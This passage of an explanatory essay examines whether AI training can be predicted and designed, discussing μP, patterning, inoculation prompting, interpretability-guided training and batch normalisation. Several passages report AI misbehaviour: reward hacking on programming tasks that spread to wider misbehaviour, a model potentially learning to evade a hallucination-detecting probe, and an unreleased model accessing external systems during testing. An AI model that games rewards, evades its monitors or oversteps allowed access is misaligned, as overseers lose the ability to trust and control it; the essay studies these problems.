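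They also tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 using a model with 40 million parameters. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the final run, and the result was about as good as the published GPT-3 model of twice the size. They report two flaws in this comparison. They trained their model with more precise arithmetic than the earlier ones, because training kept failing otherwise. They also retrained the original 6.7-billion-parameter model as a control, but mistakenly gave it a different kind of attention. Either difference could account for some of the improvement.

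A smaller experiment on translation made a fairer comparison by giving both methods the same amount of computation, enough to test 64 combinations on a network a quarter as wide or five on the full-sized network. The experiment repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.33 with transfer and 35.00 without it. The difference was larger among the lower-scoring searches, where the bottom quarter scored 35.27 or less with transfer and 33.62 or less without it.

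Yang and colleagues had a theoretical argument that settings transfer across widths, but only experiments to support transfer across depths, batch sizes and lengths of training. They listed weight decay among the settings that their method doesn't transfer, and the best size for the initial weights didn't transfer well to deeper networks.

### Why the recipe works

Weight decay may in fact be what makes the method work for most of training. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer in Practice*, tested μP's assumptions while language models were training. They looked at how much one step changes a layer's output, compared with the size of that output:

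relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how much better the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. The initial weights are random and hardly line up with the inputs, whereas the update is calculated from those inputs, so the ratio is at first roughly proportional to the square root of the width. μP compensates by making the relative change in weights smaller in wide networks. But when Kosson and colleagues trained language models, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. After that, wide and narrow networks need the same relative change in weights, so μP's steps for wide networks are too small.

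Weight decay can correct this. At each step it multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Eventually this shrinking balances the growth caused by the updates, and the relative change in weights settles at a level proportional to √(ηλ). If a network is made 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. With λ fixed, the relative change falls to a quarter. If λ is multiplied by 16, the relative change stays the same, which is what the wide network needs. Developers use both approaches, but Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates transferred well only when λ was increased to offset the smaller η.

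They conclude that μP helps mainly by making wide networks take smaller steps at the start of training. They could get most of the same benefit by raising the learning rate more gradually during that period. If they are right, engineers have been using a method that works, but the explanation it is based on holds only briefly during training.

Simon and colleagues consider hyperparameter transfer a success for theory but concede that the theory "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". The theory describes networks whose width approaches infinity, while real networks are much narrower. Yang and colleagues had noticed a related puzzle. Transfer works only if the small network is wide enough for its best learning rate to have settled, and it is useful only if the large network still has a much lower loss. Nobody knew why the best learning rate should settle at a much smaller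 width than the loss. Simon and colleagues cite later evidence that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width increases and largely determine the best settings.

Many developers of open models have used versions of μP, and Kosson and colleagues think some commercial laboratories probably use something similar. But *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) cites several studies with mixed findings for language models and image generators.

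Hyperparameter transfer meets a useful specification, but one that covers how well training works and not what the model learns. Two models with perfectly tuned learning rates could still differ greatly in how often they mention goblins.

### Working backwards from structure to data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) try to calculate which training data will produce a chosen structure inside a network. They first measure how the structure responds to the data.

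Researchers can estimate the effects of many changes to the training data without retraining a network for each one. They take a trained network and sample many slightly altered versions of its weights, favouring versions that still fit the data well. For each component, such as an attention head, they record how much the alterations raise the overall loss and how they affect the loss on each token in a sample of text. The covariance between the rise in overall loss and the effect on a token's loss estimates how the component would respond if that token counted for slightly more in training.

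The estimates form a matrix, χ, with a row for each measure of structure and a column for each kind of data. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh

Here dh is the change in how much each kind of data counts, and dμ is the resulting change in structure. (This μ has nothing to do with μP.) To design the data, Wang and Murfet choose dμ first and solve for dh:

dh = χ†dμ

The symbol χ† stands for the pseudo-inverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target, or comes as close to it as possible.

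Suppose there are two structures and two kinds of data, and

χ = diag(2, 0.5)

This means one extra unit of the first kind of data strengthens the first structure by 2, one extra unit of the second kind strengthens the second structure by 0.5, and neither affects the other structure. Strengthening the first structure by 1 takes 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5 units of data. Strengthening the second by 1 takes 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 units, or four times as much. If the second kind of data had an effect of 0 instead of 0.5, no change to these data could strengthen the second structure, and the designer would need other data or another method.

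Errors in the estimates also have a larger effect when links are weak. If both numbers in χ are 0.1 lower than estimated, the first structure will strengthen by 0.95 instead of 1, but the second by only 0.8. A weak link also requires a large change, and the equation is an approximation for small ones.

Real matrices have thousands of columns and are much less tidy. But singular value decomposition, a standard technique, can split any matrix into separate pairs, each linking one pattern in the data to one pattern in the structure. Each pair then behaves like one of the two numbers in the example.

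### Speeding up or preventing a circuit

Earlier work on a language model with 3 million parameters had linked repeated phrases in the text to the induction circuit, which continues a pattern by finding an earlier example. Wang and Murfet changed how much the tokens most strongly linked to this circuit counted in the loss, then retrained the model four times at each setting.

| Weight of the linked tokens | Result |
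|---|---|
| 0 | Induction heads hardly formed |
| 1, as in ordinary training | Usually one induction head, sometimes two |
| 2 | Induction heads formed earlier and were stronger |
| 4 | Induction heads formed earlier and were stronger, and there were often three |

The results went in the predicted direction, but the prediction was fairly easy to make. Anyone who knows what an induction circuit does could guess that a model won't develop one if training gives no weight to the repeated phrases it helps predict. A control that reweighted the same number of unrelated tokens would have helped to show how much the effect depended on choosing the right ones. Giving the linked tokens zero weight also had side effects, somewhat changing the attention heads' responses to numbers and parts of words.

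### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment is more informative, because common sense doesn't suggest the answer. Wang and Murfet trained small networks to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed, as "(()())" is. The training data contained no badly formed strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking that every bracket closes properly or by just counting whether the numbers match. They then tested the networks on the missing strings. A network that checks that every bracket closes properly rejects these strings and scores close to 1, while one that only counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

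To influence which rule the networks learned, Wang and Murfet used a result from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities using the data. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the one whose weights can vary more without worsening the fit ends up more probable.

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how tightly a solution constrains the weights. Suppose we allow the loss to rise slightly above its minimum and measure the volume of nearby weights that stay within that limit. If halving the allowed rise shrinks this volume to a quarter, λ is 2, and if it shrinks the volume to an eighth, λ is 3. When two solutions are compared using n training examples, the odds in favour of the one with the lower λ are roughly n raised to the difference between their λ values. With 10,000 examples, a solution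 with λ = 2 is therefore favoured over one with λ = 3 by about 10,000 to 1.

Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. One kind was almost properly nested but had two extra closing brackets at the end, and their measurements suggested that adding it would make the nesting rule less probable. Another kind had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and they expected it to make the counting rule less probable. Both rules correctly reject all of these strings, so a network could not learn directly from any added example which rule to follow. They then trained 100 networks on each version of the data.

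| Training data | Average score on the test strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more strings that are almost nested | 0.004 |
| With more strings that are almost equal | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. This was a clear success, although most networks already tended to count. With the almost equal strings, more networks learned the nesting rule, but the average was 0.497, so this training is far from reliably producing that rule.

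The second change also didn't work as Wang and Murfet had planned. They meant to raise λ for the counting rule, but λ fell for both rules, and fell most for nesting. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that assumes small changes. If they had reported only the scores, readers would have taken the result as stronger evidence for the theory than it was.

The method also assumes that ordinary training tends to find solutions that are probable under Bayesian inference. Wang and Murfet call this a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support. If it is false for large models, the calculation could correctly identify the more probable rule while training produced the other one. Estimating χ also takes a lot of computation, and they note that nobody has yet connected these measures of structure to properties such as safety.

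### Asking for a bad habit during training

Developers mostly want to control behaviour, and they often have data that teach a useful skill together with a bad habit. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues), suggest adding to the training examples an instruction to show the bad habit, and leaving it out when people use the model.

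In one experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once they removed the instruction.

They propose that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. For a single token, the push to make the token in the training data more likely is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a model would start its answer with a Spanish word 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% with it, the push towards Spanish is proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. Preventative steering with persona vectors works similarly, but it supplies the trait by changing the model's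 activations, while inoculation uses an instruction.

If this explanation is right, instructions that bring out the trait more strongly before training should also suppress it more effectively afterwards. Wichers and colleagues found this pattern, so developers can compare several instructions with little compute and choose one before they train anything. The explanation also accounts for an earlier result, in which training a model on insecure code didn't make it misbehave in other areas if the user in the examples had asked for insecure code for a class.

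Anthropic tested the idea on models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then begun to misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding one line that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the models still cheated more than 99% of the time.

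Inoculation is still a rough design method. The developer has to know which trait to name, which would have been difficult with the goblins. The explanation predicts that the trait will weaken but not by how much, so developers can't yet use inoculation to meet a specification such as "fewer than 1% of answers". The model also learns to show the trait when the instruction is present, so a user who writes something similar might bring it back.

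### Selecting what a model learns from each example

Goodfire's 2026 essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes a more ambitious plan. The company, which develops tools for interpreting neural networks, wants to use these tools during training to choose what a model learns from each example. It calls this intentional design.

The essay's main illustration is a text in which someone solves sums while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to split the update from this text into features with labels such as arithmetic, pirate speech, encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then accept the arithmetic part of the update and reject the rest.

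According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate part of each update doesn't work, because the model learns pirate speech in another way. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, the strength of its pirate accent is a + b, and the loss is (a + b − 3)². If we hold a at 0, training raises b to 3, and the accent becomes as strong as if we had trained both weights. Goodfire says that other algorithms avoid this problem.

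Goodfire also used interpretability to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect them, and used the probe's output as a reward. With this reward, a model could learn to change its activations so that the probe misses hallucinations, and go on hallucinating. Goodfire therefore runs the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which reads the answers but doesn't change during training. The model being trained can then influence the probe only through what it writes. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, and that the probe could still detect them in the trained model. The model could in principle still learn to make false statements that the probe misses, so the result needs a check that doesn't involve the probe. For similar reasons, the company suggests using one set of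 interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing.

These are a company's claims about its own methods. The essay names patterning and preventative steering among its inspirations. Researchers elsewhere have published measurements of both, but they used fairly small models and did not test Goodfire's algorithms. Goodfire says its techniques can so far only shape relatively simple behaviours and rewire small circuits. It hopes eventually to specify complicated behaviours and have training reliably produce them.

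### Depicting women at a chosen rate

Biderman and colleagues propose a specification that sounds much simpler. When someone asks an image generator for a person in a certain profession, the share of images showing women should match women's share of that profession in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. They ask what share of the training images should show women, and say that no existing training method produces the desired result.

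If 30% of engineers are women, a model trained on pictures of engineers in which 30% show women may not produce women 30% of the time. One reason is that people caption pictures of men and women differently. Suppose 300 of 1,000 pictures of engineers show women. The captions mention gender for 200 of the women, as in "female engineer", but for only 100 of the 700 men. That leaves 100 women and 600 men with the plain caption "engineer". A model that learned these data perfectly would respond to the prompt "engineer" with a woman only 14% of the time. With the same captioning habits, women would have to appear in about 52% of the training pictures to reach 30%.

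Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found evidence of this in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), which Biderman and colleagues cite. The image generator Stable Diffusion seemed to exaggerate the gender imbalances in its training data considerably, but most of the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers accounted for differences between the training captions and their own prompts.

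A model can also distort the rate when it generates images. Many image generators have a setting that makes pictures match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. If the setting squared the odds of showing a woman, a 30% rate would fall to about 16%. The true relationship may differ by profession and model.

Classifiers, which label images instead of making them, can exaggerate imbalances too. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding by Hall and others that this happens mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than the thing the classifier has to identify. If a network can easily detect that a picture shows a woman but not what job she is doing, it may use her gender to predict the job. Nobody knows how far this finding applies to image generators. Filtering the training images can also change the rate, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 2.

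A designer would therefore have to measure how the output responds to the data and work backwards, as in patterning. The professions can also affect one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra percentage point of women among the pictures of engineers raises the share of women in generated engineers by 0.8 points and in generated scientists by 0.2. Each extra point among the pictures of scientists raises the share in generated scientists by 0.5 points and in generated engineers by 0.3. Then

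χ = [0.8 0.3; 0.2 0.5]

where the first row gives the effects on engineers and the second gives the effects on scientists. To raise the share among generated engineers by 10 points without changing the scientists, the designer has to add 14.7 points of women to the pictures of engineers and remove 5.9 points from the pictures of scientists. Someone who looked at each profession separately would add 12.5 points to the pictures of engineers and leave the pictures of scientists alone. That would reach the target for engineers but also raise the share among generated scientists by 2.5 points. With hundreds of professions there would be tens of thousands of such effects to measure, and they might change with the size of the model.

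The rate also has to be fairly stable from one training run to the next. Gender bias varied widely among the copies of BERT that differed only in their seeds. If image generators vary as much, a recipe could be right on average and still miss the target in most individual runs. The specification therefore needs a tolerance, such as "within 3 points for nine professions in ten", and the recipe has to be tested over several training runs. Even a model that passed could show men and women in the same job in stereotyped ways, because the specification covers only how often women appear.

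## Whether each ability requires the one before, and whether they add up to understanding

Biderman and colleagues claim that each ability requires everything the previous one did, and more. This fits the fact that developers can predict a model's loss fairly well, but nobody can yet design an image generator that depicts women at a chosen rate. However, people have often been able to cure or build something long before they could explain it.

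### Cures and engines that came before their theories

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six remedies to six pairs of sailors with scurvy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. A surgeon who knew this result could cure scurvy without knowing that it was caused by a lack of vitamin C, which chemists identified only around 1930. He could also predict that the next patient would recover if he ate lemons, so the ability to intervene brought some ability to predict. But he couldn't reliably predict which other fruits would work. Many doctors credited the acid in the fruit, and in the nineteenth century the Royal Navy switched from lemons to limes, which are just as acidic but contain much less vitamin C. Scurvy then returned on a voyage to the Arctic.

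People can also correct a process without being able to forecast it. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without forecasting the weather. Suppose a developer measures the goblin rate at each checkpoint and adjusts the reward to remove half of the remaining excess. If the adjustments are between half and one and a half times as strong as intended, each one removes between 25% and 75% of the excess. As long as nothing else pushes the rate up, ten corrections will reduce an excess of 10 points to 0.6 points or less. The developer needs to know the direction and rough size of each adjustment's effect, but may not know what the rate would have been without it.

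Designing doesn't require the ability to correct a run either. A developer could search 500 recipes and find one that produces the desired property under every seed tried, yet not know how to correct a run that goes wrong halfway.

Steam engines are a more complicated case. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts a speech in which the researcher Ali Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, because many of its methods work well but are poorly understood. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, replied that inventions have almost always come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Quanta Magazine (2021) likewise says the laws of thermodynamics emerged from a long, confusing period in which people built engines and gradually improved them. VentureBeat reports an objection from the researcher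 Thomas Krendl Gilbert that earlier engineers built on natural science and understood the mechanisms they used.

The first practical steam engines support both sides in part. In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Scientists had measured air pressure in the 1640s, so a builder could calculate that the air would push a piston half a metre wide with a force of at most about 20,000 newtons, roughly the weight of two tonnes. But no builder could calculate how much work the best possible engine would get from its coal. That took thermodynamics, which gives

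maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the surroundings ÷ temperature of the steam)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or about 21%. At 180°C it is about 35%. Newcomen's design therefore depended on some ability to predict, but that ability came from a theory of air pressure and covered only part of what the engine did.

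### A design that outlived its explanation

Batch normalisation is a closer case, because its inventors did start from a theory of training. Each layer of a network receives its inputs from the layers before it, so whenever training changes the earlier layers, the later ones receive differently distributed inputs and have to readjust. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) named this internal covariate shift and thought that it slowed training.

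Their remedy takes each activation, calculates its mean and variance over the current batch of examples, and replaces every value x with

y = γ(x − mean)/√variance + β

The network learns γ and β along with its other parameters. Suppose an activation has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples. The mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in the earlier layers raises the original values to 12, 14, 16 and 18, the normalised values stay the same.

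With this change, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy had expected faster training, so they had both a correct prediction and a successful design.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, intervened to test whether batch normalisation improves training by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They added random noise after each normalisation step in image classifiers, and changed the noise's mean and variance at every step of training. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a network without normalisation. If stable inputs were the reason for the improvement, the noise should have removed it, but the noisy networks trained almost as well as those with ordinary batch normalisation. As a control, they added the same amount of noise to a network without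 normalisation, which then failed to train.

They also tried a broader definition of internal covariate shift, based on how much a layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. By this measure, batch normalisation often increased the shift. A simplified 25-layer network had almost no shift without normalisation and a great deal with it, yet it trained better with normalisation.

The original success, faster training, couldn't have revealed the problem with the covariate-shift explanation. If faster training had a probability of 0.9 under that explanation and under each of its rivals, observing it would leave the odds between them unchanged. But if the noisy networks' success had a probability of 0.1 under the covariate-shift explanation and 0.8 under its rivals, observing it would turn even odds into 8 to 1 against the explanation.

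Santurkar and colleagues propose that batch normalisation instead makes the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. The gradient then remains a good guide over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. They found that early in training, the gradient was nearly 100 times more predictable in this sense with batch normalisation than without it. Three other ways of normalising activations also smoothed the loss and sped up training, even though they made the inputs shift more than in a network with no normalisation. This supports the new explanation, but they didn't smooth the loss while holding everything else constant. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) accepts their evidence against covariate shift but emphasises a different benefit, that training can adjust the length and direction of a layer's weights separately.

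*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teach the original explanation, although the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that it seems invalid. Batch normalisation also has effects that its inventors didn't plan. According to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), subtracting the mean stops weights from drifting steadily downwards, and many newer networks use normalisation that omits this step. An engineer who thought that only covariate shift mattered would have no reason to expect the drift.

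Normalisation is also less essential than many engineers believed. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces the related method used in language models with tanh(αx), an S-shaped function that doesn't require calculating means or variances, and reports results at least as good.

Batch normalisation therefore shows that people can predict and design with the wrong explanation, not that they can design without predicting. They may have done the same with hyperparameter transfer.

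### Whether the order holds for abilities that come from a theory

The best defence of the ordering is that it applies only to abilities derived from a theory. People may also acquire these abilities in other ways. Biderman and colleagues themselves say that doctors treated diseases before germ theory, and that behaviourist psychologists shaped behaviour while refusing to theorise about the mind.

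On this reading, each ability requires the one before almost as a matter of logic. If a theory lets us work out the result of any change to a training run, it also lets us work out the result of changing nothing, which is a prediction. If it lets us calculate which recipe will meet a specification, we can presumably also calculate what a given recipe will produce, including one that makes a correction halfway through the run.

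Each ability requires the one before only if all three cover the same cases, because designers can choose cases that are easy to predict. A clockmaker who can't predict where a falling leaf will land can still build a pendulum clock that keeps good time. Similarly, designing reliable training on a small, carefully written dataset may be easier than predicting what a model will learn from an ordinary collection of web pages.

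The defence also makes the abilities less useful as evidence. Biderman and colleagues proposed them as signs that researchers are acquiring a theory. But if an ability counts only when it comes from a theory, a judge has to establish that researchers have a theory before counting the ability. A successful design would no longer show by itself that its makers can predict or intervene, since they might have found it by searching. Pearl's levels can't establish that connection, because designing isn't one of them.

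False theories make the problem worse. Ioffe and Szegedy derived their method from a theory that was probably wrong. If abilities derived from false theories count, each ability still requires the one before, but even a successful design may not show understanding. If only true theories count, the judge has to know which theories are true. A judge can partly avoid this by asking which step of the theory led to the design and testing that step, as Santurkar and colleagues did with their noise. But the evidence of understanding would then come from the design and the test together.

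### Understanding as knowledge or as ability

Whether someone with a useful but false theory understands anything depends on what understanding is. In *Understanding Phenomena*, Kelp (2015) divides philosophers into two camps. Explanationists, among whom he counts Carl Hempel, Wesley Salmon and Kareem Khalifa, say that understanding is essentially knowledge of correct explanations, and that the ability to predict or design is evidence of it. Manipulationists, including Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, say that understanding is itself an ability, roughly the ability to work with a representation of the thing understood.

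Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, gives the example of a professor and a first-year student who both understand why the sky is blue. The professor understands it better because she knows more of the correct explanations and how they fit together. Two people might both know that A and B help to cause C, but only one might know whether A works through B or separately. Khalifa also thinks the standard for understanding depends on the context. Someone who knows only that the accelerator makes a car go may understand the car well enough to drive it but not to repair it.

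De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, focus on whether scientists can use a theory. They count a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Suppose we heat a gas in a sealed steel bottle. Anyone who thinks of the gas as moving molecules can see that faster molecules will hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. Someone who could only run a computer simulation might get the exact pressure but wouldn't meet the criterion.

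Intelligibility depends on people's skills as well as on the theory, so the same theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt later added that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation that is based on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. He accepts that a shadow explains the height of a flagpole in some contexts, and many philosophers would consider this a reason to reject his view.

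The manipulationists' strongest argument is that someone can know an explanation without being able to do anything with it. For example, a student might memorise that an object's acceleration depends on the forces acting on it, but be unable to say what happens if a force doubles. An explanationist can reply that the student knows a sentence but few of the connections that make up the explanation. This is plausible, but someone judging the student's understanding would probably check for those connections by asking the student to use them.

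Kelp uses thought experiments to object to manipulationism. In one, a woman invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants evolved from pygmy elephants on the sea floor. She can correct small errors in the story and draw many conclusions from it, but this doesn't help her understand elephants. Kelp thinks she wouldn't understand their evolution even if the story happened to be true, because she would only have guessed it. In another, a being knows everything but can't make inferences or predictions. It seems to understand everything, even though it lacks the ability that manipulationism requires.

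The elephant story is the more serious objection here, because a laboratory could also invent a persuasive explanation of its model. The objection about the all-knowing being matters less, because a judge could find out what the being knows only if it could at least answer questions.

Both camps also have trouble with an argument of Galileo's. Suppose heavy stones fell faster than light ones. If we tied a light stone to a heavy one, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair is heavier, so it should also fall faster than the heavy stone alone. This is a contradiction, so weight can't determine how fast they fall. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that someone who follows this reasoning gains understanding without an explanation, because they still don't learn what does determine the speed. Khalifa replies that knowing an explanation is the ideal, and that other knowledge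 gives understanding to the extent that it provides similar benefits.

Kelp thinks that understanding is well-connected knowledge, and that we can say someone understands something if they know enough to do whatever task the context requires.

### Theories that are false but useful

In a 2015 paper, de Regt argued that understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how it will behave, and that the theory doesn't have to be true. Scientists often rely on theories they know are false. Newton's law of gravitation gives slightly the wrong orbit for Mercury, and general relativity has replaced the force it describes with curved spacetime, but physicists still use Newton's law to understand the tides. If understanding required true theories, de Regt argued, we would have to say that scientists understand very little.

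Explanationists can answer that Newton's law is approximately true, which is enough. Khalifa's account also allows the view that an explanation has to be right only about what people can observe. On either version, using a false theory can bring understanding when its errors don't matter to the question. That seems a good answer for Newton's law, but it works less well for theories whose central idea is wrong, such as phlogiston, even though chemists once used it to make sense of burning.

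De Regt's requirement that an explanation fit the evidence rules out many bad theories. But a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories, invented to fit the known facts, could still satisfy his conditions. De Regt also treats fit and consistency as values that scientists can apply with some flexibility, which makes such stories harder to exclude.

Internal covariate shift is a good test of the two views. Engineers in 2016 could easily use the idea to work out what would happen in a network without exact calculation, and it fitted what they had seen. An explanationist would say they didn't understand why batch normalisation worked, even though they had good reason to think they did. If fitting the evidence means fitting what people know at the time, de Regt's criterion implies that they understood it until 2018. If it means fitting everything anyone could observe,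 they never understood it. The second reading is more plausible, but it makes understanding almost as hard to verify as truth.

### Marking an opaque success

Suppose a laboratory has a predictor that is always right but that nobody can explain. The nearest real example is TabPFN, which forecast the Delphi models' losses. Such a tool could earn full marks on a test of prediction alone, but explanationists would give the laboratory no marks for its forecasts on a test of understanding, because a correct forecast isn't an explanation.

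De Regt and Dieks would probably agree, because the owners can't recognise the consequences of a theory if all they can do is run the tool. So the two camps disagree less about black boxes than about people who make good predictions from a false theory. Daniel Wilkenfeld's looser kind of manipulationism might credit the owners with some understanding. It requires only a mental representation that someone can adjust to draw useful conclusions, and experienced users may have a rough picture of how the tool responds.

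Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which we can trust only for an outside reason, such as the oracle's track record. If a predictor has been right about 100 randomly chosen training runs, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3% of similar runs. But that record doesn't justify the same confidence about a run with a new architecture or a new kind of data.

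One might also credit the predictor, rather than its owners, with understanding. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that a machine understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, connects reliably to the thing itself and supports reliable predictions. He thinks neural networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is usually fragmented and falls short of the scientific ideal. Even if he is right, developers wouldn't understand training just because their network did. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) warns that people could become better at producing and using scientific knowledge while becoming less able to understand, contest and direct it.

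A judge should therefore mark reliability and understanding separately. An opaque recipe that has worked under 100 seeds deserves high marks for reliability, and that may be enough for a developer who plans to repeat it exactly. To test understanding, the judge could ask the developers to predict, without running anything, which way the result would move if they halved the data, removed weight decay or changed the reward, and then make some of those changes to check the answers. This tests the skill that de Regt and Dieks describe. To satisfy explanationists, the judge could add an experiment that would turn out differently if the closest rival to the proposed explanation were true. Ioffe and Szegedy might have passed the prediction test but failed this one.

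### Judging the theory itself

Another approach is to judge the theory by its own qualities. In 1977 the philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn listed five virtues of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Biderman and colleagues list six, because they count consistency within a theory separately from consistency with other theories. They think it makes little sense to judge most AI research this way, because that research doesn't produce theories meant to make accurate predictions in many different settings.

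*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts Kuhn's list and several others for research on how neural networks work internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to describe the model itself, refer to real things inside it, give a step-by-step causal account and make testable predictions. They propose comparing the explanations that pass by their virtues, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. They define accuracy as the probability an explanation gives to the data used to build it, and fruitfulness as the probability it gives to new data.

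An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would raise

log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose an explanation's score is the log probability it gives the data minus its length, both in bits, and we add a clause that takes 5 bits to state. If the clause makes the data 2⁸ times as probable, the score rises by 3 bits, so the original explanation was easy to improve. If it makes the data only 2² times as probable, the score falls by 3 bits. Internal covariate shift does badly by this measure because the idea was vague enough for people to redefine it when one version failed.

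Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that connect several facts. Suppose an explanation gives the words "goblin" and "gremlin" each a 0.5 probability of becoming more common in a model's output, and a 0.5 probability that both will. If the two changes were independent, the joint probability would be 0.25, so the explanation gains log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit for connecting them.

| What a judge looks for | Biderman and colleagues' abilities | Kuhn's virtues | Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria |
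|---|---|---|---|
| Success on new data | Predicting | Accuracy | Fruitfulness |
| Correct claims about causes | Intervening | None specifically | A causal account, which they require |
| Building to a specification | Designing | None specifically | Usefulness for a task, as one kind of fruitfulness |
| Few assumptions | None | Simplicity | Simplicity |
| Connections between different facts | None specifically | Scope | Unification |

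An opaque predictor can do well in the first row, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject it as an explanation because it gives no causal account. By their criteria, existing methods also have weaknesses. Circuit-based explanations give causal accounts but seldom connect one circuit to another or appeal to general laws. Sparse autoencoders can be easy to vary because researchers can keep adding features without a clear reason.

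The virtues are most useful when two explanations fit the same observations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that published contradictory explanations of the same kind of network, both of which seemed valid. But virtues can conflict, and nobody has a formula for how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers also disagree about how to measure simplicity. Counting an explanation's parts treats a complicated part the same as a simple one, while the length of its description depends on what the reader already knows.

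The virtues also apply only to a stated theory, whereas a judge can test a laboratory's abilities without one. OpenAI's account of the goblins is specific enough to assess. It is simple, but we can't tell whether it is fruitful without results from new training runs.

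## Whether AI development needs a theory of training

A developer who only wants a model that doesn't mention goblins may not care whether OpenAI's explanation of why models mention them is fruitful. Biderman and colleagues reply to four objections to seeking a theory of training: that trial and measurement are enough, that neural networks are too complicated for a theory, that the research should be left to AI systems, and that urgent harms should be dealt with first. Simon and colleagues answer several of the same objections and argue that a theory is already taking shape.

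### Trial and measurement

Developers built today's AI largely by trying changes and keeping the ones that improved a model's scores. Nguyen contrasts this with aeronautics, where engineers check that a machine behaves as a well-understood theory implies. In AI, he argues, testing takes the place of understanding. Adding computation and data has also improved models more dependably than researchers have found good explanations. A laboratory with a fixed budget could therefore reasonably spend it on a larger model and more tests.

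Biderman and colleagues agree that these methods work but object that developers who rely on them can't foresee failures, and that success at one scale only partly predicts success at the next. Test results can also be misleading. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognise cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, and a small change in the choice of tests can change which method ranks best.

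Rare faults are especially hard to find by testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 10,000. Developers who try it on 1,000 tasks have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. But if users give it a million tasks a day, it will do so about 100 times a day. If the developers knew what caused the fault, they could test the model on the tasks most likely to trigger it.

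In August 2026 OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. Testing is a poor substitute for prediction when the test itself can do harm, and this model had already reached other systems by the time OpenAI found the problem. People who favour trial and measurement can still point out that OpenAI found it before releasing the model, and that the company can restrict a model's network access without knowing why the model misbehaved.

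### Too complicated for a theory

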